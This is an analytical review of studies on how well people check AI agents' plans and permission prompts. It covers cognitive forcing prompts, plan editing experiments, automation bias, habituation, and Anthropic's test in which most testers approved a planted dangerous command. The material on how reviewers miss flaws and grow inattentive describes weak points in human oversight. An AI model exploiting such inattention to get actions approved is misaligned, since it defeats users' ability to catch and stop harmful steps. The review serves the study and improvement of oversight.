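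The reviews didn't justify emphasizing the positives. Of the 27 printed in the paper's appendix, 18 contain a complaint, such as notes failing to sync between devices or recurring reminders disappearing. The draft nevertheless described "a largely positive user experience" and dismissed the problems as minor friction. A participant could catch the error by questioning step 5 or comparing the draft with the reviews.

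Participants first rated how well they understood the plan and how close the plan and draft were to being ready, on a scale from 1 to 5. After the part of the study that differed between groups, they rated readiness again and wrote feedback for improving the plan or draft, or entered "No feedback". The instructions included a warning that the researchers would review the feedback for correctness and quality.

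### Three kinds of prompt and a control group

Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make users think about the material before going on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist can serve this purpose. Nobody had tested these steps on plans before. Earlier experiments had found that they can reduce overreliance on single AI recommendations, though people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

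The control group of 60 people saw only a "Proceed" button. The 45 people in the assumptions group had to choose at least one step of the plan and say what assumptions might lie behind it. They could tick suggested answers or type their own. The 50 people in the what-if group picked the step they thought most critical and described what would happen if it failed or changed. A final group of 59 answered both sets of questions, assumptions first.

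The two prompts target different skills in psychologist Diane Halpern's critical thinking framework. Naming assumptions is a form of argument analysis, and imagining a changed step is a form of hypothesis testing. Neither prompt had right or wrong answers. The assumptions group had to examine only one step per task to continue but examined more than one on average, so at least some participants were not clicking through as fast as possible.

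### How the groups compared

The researchers scored an answer as accurate if the written feedback identified the planted error or, for a sound plan, did not report a false one. They also calculated an overreliance rate, roughly the share of answers that missed the error in the three flawed tasks, and an underreliance rate, the share that reported a false error in the two sound ones.

The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance and the what-if group the highest, a statistically significant difference (chi-square 10.25, p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The paper shows the rates only in a bar chart. With 135 judgements in one group and 150 in the other, the reported effect size (Cramér's V = 0.19) corresponds to a gap of about 15 to 20 percentage points, unless overreliance was very rare or very common.

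No prompt differed significantly from the control, so the experiment doesn't establish that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance, although according to the paper's abstract it "most effectively reduced overreliance". The gap between the assumptions and what-if prompts could instead have arisen because the what-if questions distracted people from the flaw. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. If the assumptions prompt really cut overreliance by 10 percentage points, a study of this size would be more likely to miss the effect than detect it.

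The false-alarm results hint that the assumptions prompt helped people tell good plans from bad ones. The assumptions group had the lowest underreliance, meaning they rejected sound plans least often, and the control group had the highest. A prompt that only made people more suspicious would have led them to reject more sound plans as well as more flawed ones. However, this is weak evidence because none of the differences in underreliance were significant.

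The test behind the significant result treated the 285 judgements as independent, although each person made three of them and a careful person is likely to be careful every time. A correlation of about 0.24 between one person's judgements would be enough to make the result non-significant by the paper's own threshold.

Dropouts are the other concern. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started almost equal in size. The assumptions group finished with 45 people and the control group with 60, so roughly a quarter of the assumptions group must have left. If the least patient people quit, those who stayed would look more careful. But 59 people finished in the group that answered both sets of questions, which was more work, so tedium probably doesn't fully explain the dropouts.

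People in the assumptions group also changed their readiness rating more often than the control group did (corrected p = 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the task and for differences between individuals. The measure counts changes in either direction, so a changed rating isn't necessarily a better one.

The extra questions did not noticeably raise participants' reported overall workload. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not produce significantly more accurate feedback than any other condition.

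### A regression that points the other way

Ghosh and colleagues also analysed accuracy with a logistic regression, which estimates each prompt's effect on the odds of an accurate answer while allowing for the task and for differences between people. The assumptions prompt looked best in the raw averages but came out worst in the regression. Its users had 0.45 times the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken at face value, this means the prompt made people worse at judging plans.

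The likeliest explanation is that the regression had its outcome reversed, with inaccurate answers counted as accurate. The order of the four groups is an exact mirror image of the order in the raw results:

| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy according to the regression | Accuracy if the outcome was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
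| Control | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

In the raw results, people were also generally less accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones, but in the regression they were more accurate on flawed plans. Adjusting for differences between people can't plausibly explain this reversal, because every participant did all five tasks. Such an adjustment can sometimes change how groups of people compare, especially if the groups were unbalanced to begin with.

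The appendix's wording supports this explanation. It gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, yet concludes that the prompt made people less likely to judge the output *incorrectly*. It also describes the regression as consistent with the raw results, which makes sense only if a low number is good. But the main text treats the 0.45 as a real reduction in accuracy and says that the raw advantage was not "driven by a uniform main effect".

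A different coding problem could explain part of the pattern. The appendix defines a score of 1 as having "correctly identified an error", which, taken literally, means nobody could score 1 on a sound plan. That would make the flawed tasks look easier, but it wouldn't put the assumptions group last, since that group had the lowest overreliance on flawed plans. Reversed coding would explain both results. The paper does not mention a coding error, and confirming one would require rerunning the analysis on the original data.

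If the outcome was reversed, the assumptions group had about 2.2 times the control group's odds of being accurate, and the difference was significant before correction (p = 0.002). That would be much stronger evidence for the prompt than the raw comparison. But the corrected p-values in the same appendix seem inconsistent. They are 0.33 for the 19-point gap between the assumptions and control groups, and 0.06 for the 9-point gap between the assumptions group and the group with both prompts. The two comparison groups had 60 and 59 people, so the larger gap should have the smaller p-value. At least one of these figures is probably wrong or mislabelled, and it remains unproven that the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt.

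The reversed figures also give the best available estimate of how often people noticed the flaws. By these figures, the control group's accuracy was about 48% on an average task. Its detection rate was probably lower, because accuracy was generally lower on flawed plans than on sound ones. Even the assumptions group probably caught fewer than two-thirds of the flaws.

### Did the assumptions prompt give the errors away?

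Some of the suggested answers in the assumptions prompt came close to revealing the planted error. Participants who opened the question about step 5 of the app report could choose between the assumption that highlighting positives "maintains team confidence and that is most important" and one that revealed the step's flaw, that "a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive".

The council minutes task has an even clearer example. The plan's flaw was leaving out the follow-up actions. Its last step was to mention the closing note of thanks, and one suggested assumption for that step read "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness," although the step itself didn't mention action items.

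The what-if questions used the same template for every plan, so they did not hint at the error. The assumptions prompt may have done better because its answer options pointed to the error, not because naming assumptions is a better way to check a plan. Participants could move on after opening a single step, so many may never have seen the revealing options.

The hints would matter less if a product could generate them too. GPT-4o wrote the assumptions questions from the individual steps, and a commercial agent could do the same. But in the experiment, GPT-4o had planted the errors on instruction. An agent that makes a mistake because it misunderstood the request may well write assumptions based on the same misunderstanding. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking one group an open question about what a step assumes and giving another group the multiple-choice version.

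Another mistake may have weakened the prompt. In the appendix, the question about the first irrelevant step in the Anne Frank task repeats the text of the step before it. If participants saw the same version, those who opened that question were asked to find the assumptions behind the earlier step instead of the irrelevant one.

### What counted as noticing

The scoring depends on the planted errors being the only real ones, but the draft for the council task contains others. It reports that a councilmember named Richardson introduced the motion and that it passed unanimously, while the minutes record only that the motion carried. A participant who caught these inventions but did not mention the missing action items would have found a serious problem, yet the answer would count as inaccurate.

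The missing step is also a debatable error. A participant could spot the omission by comparing the plan with the request, which included action items. But the minutes contain hardly any follow-up actions, so someone who read them closely might have concluded that the plan left out nothing important.

The "sound" plans are open to criticism too. In the essay task, the source file notes Canada's concern that exporting drugs to the US could cause shortages at home. The plan has a step for answering safety worries but none for shortages, and the draft never mentions shortages. The essay was meant for a policy debate at a health ministry, where someone would surely raise the point. If a participant objected to the omission, a strict coder would record a false alarm.

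The instructions made such objections more likely because they called for feedback "needed to improve the plan/draft", and almost any text can be improved. The coders then had to decide whether a suggestion such as shortening the essay counted as a claim that the plan was faulty. The paper reports how well two coders agreed when labelling participants' comments about critical thinking, but not when coding errors, which is the coding that all the accuracy results depend on.

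The experiment also cannot show which type of flaw is hardest to see. Accuracy differed significantly between every pair of tasks, but each type of error appeared in only one task, and the tasks also differed in subject, length and position in the order. The task with irrelevant steps always came last, when participants were most practised and perhaps most tired. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that error type was tied to the task and make no claims about which types are easier to detect. A better experiment would use several versions of each plan, one for each type of error and one without any, and assign them at random.

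### Catching a flaw before there is a result

These participants saw the finished draft, which contained clues that users don't have when they review a plan before the agent acts. For example, the app report's draft quotes one compliment after another, which would look odd to anyone who had just read the complaints. Without the draft, the only clue would have been the wording of step 5. Detection rates could therefore be lower when users review real plans.

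They could also be higher, because a fluent draft can reassure people that the plan worked. It can also draw their attention away from the plan, as it did for some people in the think-aloud study. Showing one group the plan alone and another the plan with its draft would settle the question.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests that people rely heavily on results when they have them. Users checking a task an agent had already carried out typically looked first at whether the final screenshot matched what they expected. Once they had an overall picture, they went back through the steps to find the mistake. Some overlooked the step where an error began because the agent had kept working and they expected it to correct itself later. Readers of a plan could similarly let a doubtful step pass because a later step might fix it.

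In the experiment by He and colleagues, people reviewed plans before execution, and some who could edit the currency plan did not split its faulty step. But the researchers measured the quality of the final plans, not how often people detected a known error.

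## When people edit a plan, does it get better?

In the largest experiment on plan editing, people who could change an agent's plans made them slightly worse on average. Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people work with a simulated daily assistant and scored the plans out of 5. The plans averaged 3.8 as the agent wrote them, and 3.6 or 3.7 after participants had the chance to edit them. This small drop combines two larger effects, since participants improved one flawed plan but damaged all three plans that had been fine to begin with.

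### Six tasks, four groups

The participants were recruited through Prolific and paid about £8 an hour. They all did the same six tasks in random order: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated when the study appeared in 2025, wrote the plans and carried them out. The results are therefore evidence of how people treat plans, but weak evidence of how good agents' plans are now.

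About half the participants could edit each plan before the agent acted, while the rest had to accept it. In each half, some people approved or corrected the agent's actions one at a time, and the others let the agent run by itself. Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people.

A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole request with every necessary detail. It scored 4 if a detail was missing or wrong, 3 if a step would lead the agent to the wrong kind of action, 2 if it broke a formatting rule, and 1 if it left out part of the request. The researchers graded the edited plans themselves, and the paper doesn't mention blind grading or report how well graders agreed.

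In the table, the two scores after editing are for the group that only edited and the group that also supervised. The last four columns show how often the agent got the task right.

| Task | Original score | Score after editing | Neither | Supervised only | Edited only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
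| 3. TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Japan trip | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The changes in plan score are statistically significant for every task except the credit card one. Sound plans started at the maximum of 5, so edits could not raise their scores. But the average scores for the credit card and TV repair plans also fell, even though those plans started at 3 and could have improved.

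Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. The researchers who tried Cocoa, by contrast, added three times as many steps as they deleted. Some participants in the daily-assistant study found the plans too detailed, and one doubted that people need to see the whole plan "as long as the job gets done". But the agent used those details to fill in its actions, so someone simplifying a plan could easily delete information the agent needed.

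### The currency exchange: a flaw that few people repaired

The user in task 1 wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The first of the plan's two main steps is to log in to the account. The second, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", has one branch for buying the euros and another for selling the dollars.

The agent took only one action per main step, so it sold the dollars only if the user split step 2 in two. Most readers would miss this problem, because the plan lists both transactions in the right order with the right amounts. A tutorial had explained the rule, and the interface had a button for splitting steps.

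Only 10% of the people who edited without supervising, and 13% of those who did both, ended up with a correct result, or about 14 of 121 people in total. The plan scores are consistent with this. A successful repair would raise a plan's score from 2 to 5, so if 10% to 13% of people made one and everyone else left the score at 2, the average would rise by 0.3 to 0.4, which matches the actual increase.

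Repairing the plan helped the people who did it a great deal, since nobody who had to accept the plan unchanged got a correct result, even when they supervised every action. But in this case, roughly seven in eight people who could edit the plan either didn't try to repair it or didn't succeed. The results don't show how many noticed a problem and fixed it badly.

The flaw in task 3 is even harder to spot by common sense. The user asks the agent to book a TV repair "and tell me the reservation number". The plan's last step is to send the user that number, which the study's appendix identifies as the mistake because none of the agent's tools could send a message. To correct the plan, participants had to delete this step, even though it appears to do what the user asked. In the automatic run printed in the appendix, the agent responded to the step by submitting the repair request a second time.

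Participants could open a list of the agent's tools, and a patient reader might have worked out from it that no tool matched the last step. But that is more like debugging an unfamiliar program than checking whether a plan makes sense. A low repair rate on tasks 1 and 3 is therefore weak evidence that people overlook mistakes in ordinary plans, such as a wrong date or a missing errand.

### The alarm: how editing broke a good plan

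In task 4, the user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, then wants to cancel Thursday's and replace it with one at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan has three steps: set the weekday alarm, cancel Thursday's, and set the new one. The agent succeeded 95% of the time when left alone, and 75% of the time in the group that edited the plan but did not supervise.

The edits themselves account for the loss. When He and colleagues left out the cases in which editing had lowered the plan's score, the two editing groups succeeded 94% and 88% of the time, almost the same as the matching groups that could not edit (95% and 89%). Judging from the figures for the first editing group, at least a fifth of its participants made the alarm plan worse.

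The paper doesn't describe individual edits to this plan, but some are easy to imagine. The heading of step 1 reads "Set the alarm for every day", although the details correctly list Monday to Friday. A user might think it wasteful to create a Thursday alarm and then cancel it, and remove the cancellation without changing step 1, which would leave two alarms on Thursday. Another might assume that an alarm at eight in the evening was a mistake and change it to the morning.

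Damage to the three sound plans was rare but severe. The 248 participants each started with three sound plans, 744 in total. When the agent acted, 717 plans had the top score, including any flawed plans that people had repaired. If 14 of those were repaired currency plans, about 41 sound plans had lost their top score, or 11% of the 363 that people could edit. Dividing the total points lost by 41 gives an average fall of roughly three points, from 5 to about 2. These estimates rely on rounded averages. If participants also fully repaired some plans in tasks 2 and 3, the number of damaged plans would be higher and the average fall smaller.

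Poor judgement or a clumsy interface might explain this pattern. Deleting a main step also deleted everything beneath it, so one wrong click could remove a whole action from the plan. Participants asked for an undo function, which suggests that they could not easily reverse a mistake. Adding an undo button, or asking users to confirm before deleting a whole step, might avoid much of the harm.

The researchers also excluded four people as outliers because more than three of their six plans were low-quality. This is a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but real users can be careless too, so the published averages may understate how much damage editing does.

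The size of the harm is also uncertain because the two editing groups had the same tools and the same alarm plan, but one lowered the plan's score to 4.3 and the other only to 4.8. People who supervised each action may have learned from earlier tasks how the agent used the plan's details, and become more careful about deleting them. Or the difference may be due to chance, in which case we know the average harm to any one plan only roughly.

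### The Japan trip: a failure that editing could not prevent

The plan for task 6 scored 5, but the agent still failed 94% of the time when nobody intervened. It tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. In the run in the appendix, it chose route 1 when it should have chosen route 2, which also affected the later hotel booking.

Anyone who read the plan carefully had good reason to feel safe, because Step 2.2 says that the agent will "ask users to select one route". In the automatic run, the agent selected the route itself. No edit could have fixed this, because the plan already included the right step. Editing alone left the success rate at 3%.

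Supervising the execution raised it to 22% or 23%, since people could then replace the wrong route with the right one, but most still didn't. Of the 124 people who supervised, 114 corrected at least one action somewhere in the study, so they were generally willing to intervene. But to catch this error, they had to compare the itinerary with a request that named seven sights or activities and fixed the date of one.

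In the study, 235 of the 717 top-scoring plans still led to a wrong result. In nearly half of those cases the agent chose the right action but gave it a wrong detail, and in nearly all the rest it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Reading or editing the plan would not have prevented either kind of error. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a user who approves a good plan still has no guarantee that the agent will follow it.

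### Did the extra work pay off?

Overall, participants' involvement made little difference to how often the agent produced correct results. The agent succeeded 54% of the time on its own, 53% with supervision, 47% with editing and 56% with both. None of the differences between these averages is statistically significant.

The group that both edited and supervised came out two points ahead of full automation overall. It did better on the currency exchange, the TV repair and the Japan trip, where automation often failed, and worse on the alarm and the flights, where automation almost always worked. People who only edited did better on the currency exchange but worse on the other five tasks. They could introduce mistakes into a plan but had no later chance to notice them.

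These averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. More tasks like the currency exchange would have made editing look useful, and more like the alarms would have made it look harmful. Half the plans were sound because He and colleagues chose them that way, so neither the 47% nor the 56% predicts how editing would affect a real product.

Involvement also took effort. On the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, participants who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Supervising the execution affected participants' ratings of effort and of their own performance. The group that did both took longer than the expected thirty minutes, so the researchers paid each member for ten more.

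Editing also made people less confident in the plans, including plans they had been free to change. They were no better at judging which plans to trust.

### What the trust score measures

After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted that its execution "can provide a correct outcome". He et al. scored the answer as calibrated trust if the person said yes to a plan with a quality score of 5, or no to any other plan. Calibrated trust averaged 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Being able to edit the plans didn't raise it, and significantly lowered it on the alarm task.

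An average of 0.50 sounds as though people were right half the time by guessing. In fact it is what someone would get by trusting everything, since three of the six plans were sound. This is close to what participants did. Among those who could not edit, the share who trusted an imperfect plan can be worked out by subtracting the score from 1, and it ranged from 79% to 97%. (The subtraction doesn't work for the editing groups, because some people's edits changed the plan's quality.)

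*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they can tell when they should. The participants who could not edit trusted about 87% of the imperfect plans and about 87% of the sound ones. If distrust counts as rejection, their detection rate and false-alarm rate were both about 13%, so their trust gave no indication of a plan's quality.

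The paper reports a strong correlation (0.72) between plan quality and calibrated trust, and concludes that people calibrate better when plans are good. But this correlation follows almost automatically from the scoring, because when nearly everyone says yes to every plan, nearly everyone scores 1 on sound plans and 0 on flawed ones. The correlation between plan quality and trust itself was only 0.06.

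The score has a deeper problem. The question asks whether the execution will succeed, but the researchers marked the answer against the quality of the plan, and the two often didn't match. The credit card plan scored only 3, yet the agent got the task right 78% of the time with no human help. Someone who trusted that plan was usually correct about the outcome, but the researchers counted them as miscalibrated. They also counted trust in the Japan plan as well calibrated because it scored 5, although it failed 94% of the time.

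A rough correction is possible for the group that neither edited nor supervised. Nothing these 63 people did could affect the result, so those who trusted a plan should have seen it succeed about as often as those who didn't. If t is the share who trusted the plan and a is the share of correct results, the expected share of people whose answer matched the outcome is

t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a)

For the credit card this is 0.79 × 0.78 + 0.21 × 0.22, or about 0.66.

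| Task | Trusted the plan | Correct result | Published score | Score against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 89% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2. Credit card | 79% | 78% | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 3. TV repair | 90% | 44% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4. Alarm | 94% | 95% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 5. Flights | 87% | 98% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6. Japan trip | 81% | 6% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Average | 87% | 54% | 0.51 | 0.53 |

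Judging participants by outcomes instead of the published score barely changes the average, but it changes the results for individual tasks a lot. On the published score, participants did worst on the three imperfect plans. Judged by outcomes, they did badly on the currency exchange and the Japan trip, where trust was almost always misplaced, and reasonably well on the credit card.

Outcomes are not a perfect standard either. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish between judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right (outcome-graded) and judging it by whether relying on the AI was a sensible policy (strategy-graded). Nobody reading the Japan plan could have known that the agent would choose the wrong route, so trusting it was reasonable even though it turned out badly.

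Participants who said "yes" when the agent went on to fail may still have answered the question fairly, because a plan that works 44% of the time *can* provide a correct outcome. Someone who thinks a plan will probably work might also want to check it before the agent moves $12,000 to a credit card, as it did in task 2. The answers would have been easier to interpret if participants had rated how likely the plan was to succeed, or said whether they would let it run unsupervised.

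According to the appendix, the agent could not carry out the credit card task correctly because the plan never looks up the full card number. But the results table shows 78% success with the plan unchanged, even under a stricter measure that requires the agent's actions to match the reference exactly. At least one of the two must be wrong or incomplete. The researchers have published their code and data as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"*, so others may be able to settle this and recalculate the trust score.

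Even allowing for these criticisms, participants trusted almost everything, whichever standard one applies. They trusted the currency plan, which never worked, about as often as the alarm plan, which nearly always did. One wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." He et al. suggest that the plans looked reliable because they were clearly structured and covered the request well. This seems likely, especially since participants couldn't have spotted some of the flaws without knowing the agent's rules.

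Participants were more sceptical once the agent had acted. In the group with no control, 11% distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted the execution. Apparently, many people who saw nothing wrong with the plan could tell that something was missing when they saw the completed actions.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the assistant as a whole. Their average scores on its four scales were between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5, and neither editing nor supervising changed them significantly. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one.

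### Would better tools or a better agent help?

More powerful editing tools do not guarantee better plans. For *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), He, Kim and colleagues (the first author is a different He) asked 13 people at an industry research lab to revise plans that could contain errors. Each plan was a diagram with a box for each subtask. A basic version let participants edit single boxes or ask a language model to redo the whole plan. An advanced version also let them merge or split boxes and ask the model to redo only a selected part.

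Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic version, but they found the merging and splitting tools less tiring than making the same changes by hand. The sample was small and no group left the plans unedited, so the study can't show whether editing improved them. It suggests, though, that a lack of editing tools was not the only cause of the poor results in the daily-assistant study.

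Users can also describe a correction and leave the rewriting to the agent, as people do when they choose "No, keep planning" in Claude Code. This avoids accidental deletions, but the agent can get the rewrite wrong. In a separate test without human participants, He, Kim and colleagues deliberately broke working plans for arithmetic problems and gave a model accurate instructions for undoing the damage. The resulting plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, and 55% of the time when it saw only the part that needed changing.

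The gap was especially wide when the repair was to restore a missing step. Rewriting the whole plan succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 13% for rewriting only part of it. These instructions were correct and precise, but a hurried user's comment may not be. Even a user who finds a flaw and explains it properly may still need to read the next draft.

A more capable agent would also change how often edits help or harm in the daily-assistant study, but it is hard to say in which direction. If more plans were sound to start with, people would have fewer flaws to fix and more good plans to spoil, so the same editing habits would do more harm. But a newer agent might notice that an edited plan no longer covers the request and ask about it, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo carried on. Repeating the experiment with a current model and the same six requests would show which effect is larger.

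## Why do people approve bad proposals, and does attention fade with repetition?

People may approve a bad proposal because they defer to the machine, take tidy writing as a sign of good work, click from habit, or no longer expect to find a problem. They may also read it carefully but lack the fact that would expose the flaw. Attention seems to fade with repetition, at least for permission prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A limited search found no similar test with plans. How far this result applies to them depends on which of these causes explains the drop.

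### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias can lead to omission errors and commission errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite contradictory information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students in a simple flight simulator.

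The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Another six times, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student obeyed none.

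Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so an inflated opinion of it can't explain these errors. On average, they thought that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. They also responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the group without the aid. Following the aid helped so often that students may not have noticed the errors it caused.

When users review a plan, approving a wrong step because the agent proposed it resembles a commission error, and overlooking a missing step because the plan doesn't mention it resembles an omission error.

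The effort needed to correct a proposal also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A user can usually refuse a permission prompt as easily as approve it. Approving a plan takes one click, but making a useful objection means working out what is wrong and typing it.

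Trained professionals also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that those who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An agent's user could likewise sincerely remember checking something that was never in the plan.

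### Tidy work looks correct

A person who writes a clear, well-organized plan has usually thought about the task, but a language model can write just as clearly when it has misunderstood the request. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people mistake ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy. This may be why participants in the daily-assistant study by He and colleagues trusted nearly every plan.

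People can keep making this mistake for a long time if nobody points it out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an adviser. Participants learned how much to rely on the adviser only when they were told whether their own answers were right. Without that feedback, an AI model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

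Bad work can also look good because it passes a test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had explained that passing didn't guarantee correct code, but participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

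Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself, so the gap overstates how much longer they looked for problems. They were also judging finished code. A plan has no tests to pass, so passing tests can't falsely reassure reviewers, but failing tests can't reveal mistakes either.

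### Clicking from habit

Habituation is a declining response to something people see repeatedly. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people respond repeatedly to the same pop-up dialog, then changed a piece of its text. When nothing in the design drew attention to the text, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third.

People who have grown used to routine notifications may also pay less attention to security warnings, an effect that Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) studied in *The Fog of Warnings*. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, about 34% of practitioners said they had become less careful about coding agents' permission requests over time.

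Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change in 400 people who regularly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient in general.

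But Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs agents do well and given them more of those. Either change would justify more approvals and fewer comments.

A visible failure may restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with sound code came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, and the two counts add up to one fewer than the paper's overall rate implies, so the contrast is fragile. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure.

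They improved more after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that attention doesn't inevitably decline over a session.

### Problems that hardly ever occur

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half the displays contained one. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect among radiologists and airport security staff.

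Someone whose mind has wandered can look at a faulty step for a long time without noticing it, so giving people as long as they want doesn't remove the problem. Classic vigilance studies used brief signals, which an observer could miss in a moment of inattention. But a medical image stays in view until the person moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and so does a plan. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

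The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven approaches that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses, using a second searcher and adding common targets to help people find the rare ones. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also made people raise more false alarms.

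The effects of habituation and rarity are hard to separate in practice. Someone who has approved 50 safe commands in a row has repeated the same click 50 times and has also seen evidence that dangerous commands are rare. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to keep the number of prompts constant and vary how many are dangerous.

### When the reviewer doesn't have the facts

Some people approve a bad proposal because nothing on the screen shows that it is bad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, analysed 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything, and the prompt doesn't show its contents.

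Sometimes reviewers have the information they need but can't interpret it. In the Python experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents had no apparent effect, which suggests that knowing how to program helped more than knowing how to use the tool.

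An agent may also do something other than what the user thought they had approved, as happened to one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Another said that when an agent hands work to other agents, "you can't really perceive" what those agents are doing.

More attention wouldn't prevent these failures, just as a closer reading of the TV repair plan alone wouldn't have exposed its flaw.

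### Anthropic's test with one dangerous command

Anthropic hired its 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the normal text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

Just 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to work out the other combinations:

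| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so they would have added little protection beyond it.

Repetition explains only part of this result. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. They may have brought the habit from their own work. They also weren't working on their own projects, and approving a destructive command in a test environment isn't necessarily careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

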